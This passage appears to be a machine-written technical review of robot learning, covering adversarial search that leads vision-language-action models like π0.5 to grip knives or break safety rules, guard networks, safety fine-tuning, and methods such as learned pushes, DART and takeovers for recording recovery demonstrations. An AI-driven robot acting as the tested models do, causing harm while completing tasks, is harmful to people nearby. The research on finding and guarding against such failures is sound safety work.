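At least 93% of π0.5's successful runs in these scenes broke a rule. Q-DEG's labelling rule could count such runs as demonstrations. The models that were better at ordinary tasks also broke more rules, probably because a robot can't set fire to a book until it has managed to turn on the stove. Training that only raises task success could therefore increase harm in scenes like these, though neither team has tested this.

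On two real arms, π0 and π0.5 completed three simple tasks more than 90% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues added a knife or put cups in the way, the robots gripped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of runs (ten per task).

### Training on the harmful runs

Zhang and colleagues used the harmful runs to train a separate guard and left the VLA unchanged. The guard is a small network that reads π0's internal activations at every step and stops the arm when its risk estimate crosses a threshold. Its data consisted of 400 harmful and 400 safe runs, which Zhang and colleagues labelled automatically using the written rules. Half of the safe runs came from scenes that contained a dangerous object, so the guard could not rely on detecting an object such as a knife.

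| | Tasks used in training | Two new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with harm, no guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Runs with harm, with guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success in ordinary scenes | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard prevented more than half of the harm even on new tasks. But stopping the arm does not complete the task or make π0 less likely to reach for the knife.

Other projects train the VLA itself. *MANIGUARD* (2026) keeps only demonstrations that complete the task and pass a safety check. Such a check would be a natural addition to Q-DEG's labelling rule. Fine-tuning on the filtered demonstrations raised the share of runs that were both successful and safe from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. However, 6% to 21% of successful runs after fine-tuning broke the safety specification, depending on the model. The training only imitates good runs, with no penalty for bad ones.

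*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains explicitly for safety. It learns a safety value like the one in the Skittles filter and trains the VLA to recover when it is near an unsafe state, instead of pursuing its task. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with an earlier method, SafeVLA, and raised task success. Its safety labels come from a vision-language model, and models of this kind missed many failures in Tabbara and colleagues' tests.

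### Success rates on selected scenes

A failure found by search shows that the model can fail in that simulated scene. Running two models on the same scenes compares them fairly on those scenes. Neither result gives the failure rate in a real kitchen, which depends on how often hard scenes occur there.

Q-DEG raised π0.5's success rate on its own hard scenes by 43.8 percentage points but lowered it on the default tasks by 2.8 points. In a mix of only these two kinds of scene, the fine-tuned model does better overall only if more than 6% of the scenes are hard. The threshold is about 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 85% for π0-FAST. Whether the gains outweigh the loss, as Zhao and colleagues say they do, depends on where the robot works.

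Four attempts are too few to label a scene "hard" with certainty. In every scene kept from the random search, π0.5 had succeeded at most three times out of four (75%). When Zhao and colleagues ran the original π0.5 on these scenes again, it succeeded in 77.4% of attempts, so some of them had looked hard only through bad luck. Similarly, RedVLA's search made π0.5 break a rule in 95.5% of cases, but when Zhang and colleagues reran each finished scene once, it broke one in 59.3%.

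Like Feldman's recorded stops, the test scenes come from the original models' failures, so they may miss weaknesses that fine-tuning introduced. Neither the tests nor the training data include scenes where the original model failed all four attempts, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning helped there.

None of this proves that a robot is safe. Q-DEG describes a scene with 25 numbers. Even if each number had only two possible values, there would be 33.6 million possible scenes, and each search tried about 800. A proof would also need a complete definition of harm. *MANIGUARD* warns that a "safe" verdict means only that the robot broke none of the written rules in the observed run.

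## Disturbing the operator to record recoveries

Q-DEG can train a robot only in scenes where the robot sometimes succeeds. Where it never succeeds, a person can steer it remotely while a program records the camera images and commands. But skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes.

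*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot on 50 ordinary demonstrations of each of four tasks. When it started from a failed state, such as a misplaced object, the robot completed none of 80 attempts. Adding 50 demonstrated recoveries per task raised its success rate from such states to 52.5%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, obtain recoveries by pushing the robot slightly off course while the operator steers and recording how the operator corrects each push.

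### A limited push on every command

At each step the operator gives a command a, and the robot executes

ã = a + αΔ.

A network computes the push Δ from the camera images, the arm's position and the operator's command. Each component of Δ lies between −1 and 1, so α limits the push along every axis. The limit was 3 millimetres of movement and 0.01 radians of rotation per step, at ten steps a second. Operators struggled to react when the push changed too often, so the program held it constant for half a second. If the operator did nothing, the gripper could drift up to 15 millimetres along an axis in that time.

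Suppose the gripper is directly above its target, a push moves it 6 millimetres to the left, and the operator steers right. The recording then contains a state to the left of the target, labelled "move right". The label is the operator's command a, not the executed command ã, so a network that imitates the operator learns the correction and not the push. Some labels will be late, because the operator keeps giving the command for the undisturbed position until they notice the push.

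### Why the push is trained to help

The adversarial searches in earlier sections look for the disturbance that does the most harm. Li and colleagues instead train the push to complete the task. The robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it finishes, so a higher total means finishing sooner. A second network, the critic Q, estimates the future reward of executing a given command in a given situation o. The push network learns to minimise the average of

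−Q(o, a + αΔ) + λ‖Δ‖²,

where λ penalises large pushes. The critic also needs to know what the operator would do next, so a third network learns to predict the operator's commands. All three networks train on the growing dataset while the operator works.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why a helpful push should still produce useful mistakes. First, the push network has the same objective as offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller on recorded actions and rewards without further trials on the robot, so the two should make similar errors. Second, the critic is inaccurate early on, so the push network favours commands that the critic overrates, and these lead to states that need correcting.

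The second reason applies mainly to the start of a session. The pushes shrank as collection went on, and the operators eventually succeeded more often with them than without, and a push that helps the operator leaves nothing to recover from. The first reason is also incomplete, because the final controller has to act alone, while the push network only adjusts a competent person's command by a few millimetres. It also doesn't explain why the method would help behaviour cloning, which uses no reward.

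### Three tasks on a Franka arm

The team tested the method on a Franka robot arm with two wrist cameras. In the "T-cube" task, the arm has to balance two cubes side by side on top of a third. In the other tasks, it has to push a USB-C cable through a hole barely wider than the cable, or remove a keycap from a keyboard with a small tool.

Three operators collected data in three ways: undisturbed, with random noise added to their commands, and with the learned push. For each method they recorded nine datasets for T-cube and five for each of the other tasks. Each dataset contained 10,000 steps for T-cube (about 17 minutes of recorded movement), 4,000 for the cable (about 7 minutes) and 3,000 for the keycap (about 5 minutes). The team does not report the operators' working hours.

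For each dataset, the team trained one controller by behaviour cloning and another by offline reinforcement learning, in which the cloned controller proposes four actions and a critic picks the best. Each controller made 20 attempts. The table also shows how often the operators succeeded while recording.

| Task | Who controls the arm | Undisturbed | Random noise | Learned push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
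| T-cube | Operator, while recording | 57.7% | 45.3% | 54.4% |
| T-cube | Behaviour cloning | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| T-cube | Offline reinforcement learning | 42% | 42% | 59% |
| Cable | Operator, while recording | 96.9% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Cable | Behaviour cloning | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Cable | Offline reinforcement learning | 35% | 56% | 67% |
| Keycap | Operator, while recording | 95.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
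| Keycap | Behaviour cloning | 63% | 69% | 72% |
| Keycap | Offline reinforcement learning | 81% | 67% | 84% |

The learned push gave the best controllers in all six comparisons. Its advantage over undisturbed collection was large for the cable but within the variation between datasets for the keycap. Its advantage over random noise was clearest for T-cube with offline reinforcement learning, where it did better on eight of the nine datasets and tied on the other.

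The comparison with random noise is flawed, though, because on T-cube and the cable the noise could be only half as large as the learned push. Some of the difference may therefore come from the size of the disturbance rather than its training.

### Whether the pushes resemble the controller's mistakes

To see when the operators corrected the robot, the team divided each T-cube attempt into five phases and measured how far the operator's command changed in the direction opposite to the push over the next half second. With the learned push, most of the correction came while the operator was placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures occur. With random noise, much of it came afterwards, as the arm withdrew.

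The learned push therefore prompts the operator to make corrections at a useful moment, but it may still differ in direction from the trained controller's errors. The team does not report running the trained controller on the recorded images and comparing its errors with the pushes, which could have checked this. They also do not report training a push to cause failures, which could have tested whether the helpful objective matters.

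### Random noise fitted to the learner's errors

An older method measures the learner's errors directly. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, record some undisturbed demonstrations, train a network on them, and compute the difference e between the network's command and the demonstrator's at each recorded state. They then add random noise to later demonstrations, with the covariance matrix

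Σ = c × average of eeᵀ.

If the network's errors are typically four times as large sideways as vertically, the noise is too. The constant c makes the noise larger than the measured errors to account for the bigger errors the network will make once it drifts from the demonstrations.

Four people used this method to teach a robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each recorded 10 undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more at each noise level, so every network trained on 40. Networks trained without noise succeeded in 49% of attempts, compared with 79% for those trained with c = 3 and 72% for those trained with c = 6. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the larger noise was too much for the operators.

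Unlike DART's noise, the random noise in the Franka experiments had the same limit on every axis, whatever errors the learner made, so those experiments do not show that a learned push is better than DART. A learned push can adapt to each situation, whereas DART uses the same covariance everywhere. But DART bases its noise on errors that the learner actually makes.

### Taking over after a mistake

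In DAgger, the expert labels states that the learner reaches, often without controlling the robot. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people give worse labels when their commands affect the robot late or not at all. In their method, a person watches the learner, takes over when it enters a dangerous situation, and hands back control once the robot is safe. Only the commands given during a takeover become new labels.

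Kelly and colleagues trained a controller to steer a car between parked cars, using 10,000 labels from ordinary driving and five further rounds of up to 2,000 labels each. They then tested each method on a real car for roughly a kilometre. Their controller had no collisions and never left the road. The behaviour-cloned controller had one collision and left the road six times, while the DAgger controller had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving for firm conclusions.

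Hu and colleagues noticed that operators who take over usually push the task forward from an awkward position, which is hard to imitate. Their own operators instead return the robot to a familiar position and complete the current step, and the run then ends. This teaches the robot to try again. If a robot succeeds in half its attempts and can always return to the start, it succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

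With 5 hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts. An earlier project reached 75% with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations, but it used a different robot, and Hu and colleagues estimated the hours by assuming one minute per demonstration. On their own robot, their method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations. It also did better than takeovers in which the operator didn't return the robot to a familiar position. The data budget leaves out runs that succeeded without a takeover, although an operator had to watch those too.

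Takeovers do not always provide good labels. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated arm. They tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, and a separately trained critic scored their corrections lower than ordinary demonstrations. In the same states, the critic scored the finished controller's preferred actions at least as highly as the corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore gives the learner a bonus reward for the person's actions, which encourages it to explore them without treating them as correct.

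Li and colleagues object that a person can take over only after the robot has made a mistake, and that some mistakes, such as breaking a delicate object, cannot be undone. They add that only the first moments after a takeover show how to correct the robot's error, because the person soon steers it back to states that an expert would visit anyway. These arguments are plausible, but the team did not test takeovers on the Franka tasks.

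### A second person who moves the objects

The disturbance can also come from the scene. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), one person steers the robot while another moves a piece of fruit as the gripper approaches it, moves a plate, or changes the instruction halfway through the task. The operator has to adapt, so one recording contains several corrections.

The team recorded 80 disturbed episodes and 120 ordinary ones, with about the same number of camera frames in each set. A disturbed episode took 40 seconds to record and 15 to label, compared with 25 and 10 for an ordinary one. The total times are similar, at 73 minutes for the disturbed set and 70 for the ordinary set, but recording disturbed episodes requires two people. If both are present for all of the recording, the disturbed set takes about 127 person-minutes.

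The extra labour appears to be worthwhile. A π0 model trained on a fifth of the disturbed data, which would have taken about 25 person-minutes to collect, had an average success rate of 65%, compared with 24% for the model trained on all the ordinary data and 89% for the one trained on all the disturbed data. However, the ordinary demonstrations always had the fruit near the centre of the table, and the resulting model failed every time the fruit was elsewhere. Varying the fruit's position between ordinary demonstrations might have closed much of the gap, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. They also ran only ten trials per task.

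### What an hour of an operator's time buys

Recoveries take longer to record than ordinary demonstrations because somebody first has to set up a failure. Ge and colleagues measured an average of 49 recoveries per operator hour, compared with 62 ordinary demonstrations. People using their bare hands instead of the robot recorded 517 recoveries an hour. With a training method designed for such recordings, adding 300 of them per task, about 35 minutes' work, raised the robot's success rate when starting in failed states from 52.5% to 85%. The rate was only 8.8% when the training data included bare-hand recoveries but none recorded on the robot, since a hand's movements do not show a gripper how to move. The recoveries also start from failures that people staged, which may differ from those the robot would cause.

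A disturbance removes the need to stage failures, but it can slow the operator down. In the Franka experiments, the five cable datasets contained 260 attempts without a disturbance and 189 with the learned push. Because the datasets were the same size, the disturbed attempts took over a third longer on average.

Recorded time also leaves out much of the work. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators needed 64 person-hours, including preparation, resets and breaks, to record 24 hours of demonstrations. At that ratio, a 17-minute T-cube dataset would take about 45 minutes of operator time. Papers are difficult to compare because, as *Mulligan* (2026) notes, some report total session time and others report only the time of recorded movement. Nobody has compared learned pushes, DART, takeovers and a second person on the same task with equal operator time.

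### Safety while recording

With learned pushes, the operator keeps steering throughout, and each push is small. Operators' success rates were 2 to 3 percentage points lower than in undisturbed collection. These rates measure only how often operators finished the task, and Li and colleagues do not report contact forces or damage.

Takeovers carry more risk because a partly trained controller runs until somebody reacts. Kelly and colleagues used simulated obstacles and a safety driver in their road tests, and they consider the method unsuitable where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. In DART's simulated test with a walking humanoid, noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by 5%, while the controllers that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the demonstrator. When a second person disturbs the scene, that person may have to reach near a moving gripper. Huang and colleagues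 report no safety measurements.

All these projects measured success or crashes in tests, and none tried to prove that a trained controller is safe. Laskey and colleagues' proofs cover only how closely noisy demonstrations match the learner's own runs. The limit α is exact but applies only during recording. Li and colleagues did not measure how large a push their trained controllers can withstand, whereas Junnarkar's pendulum certificate covers every disturbance up to a stated size.
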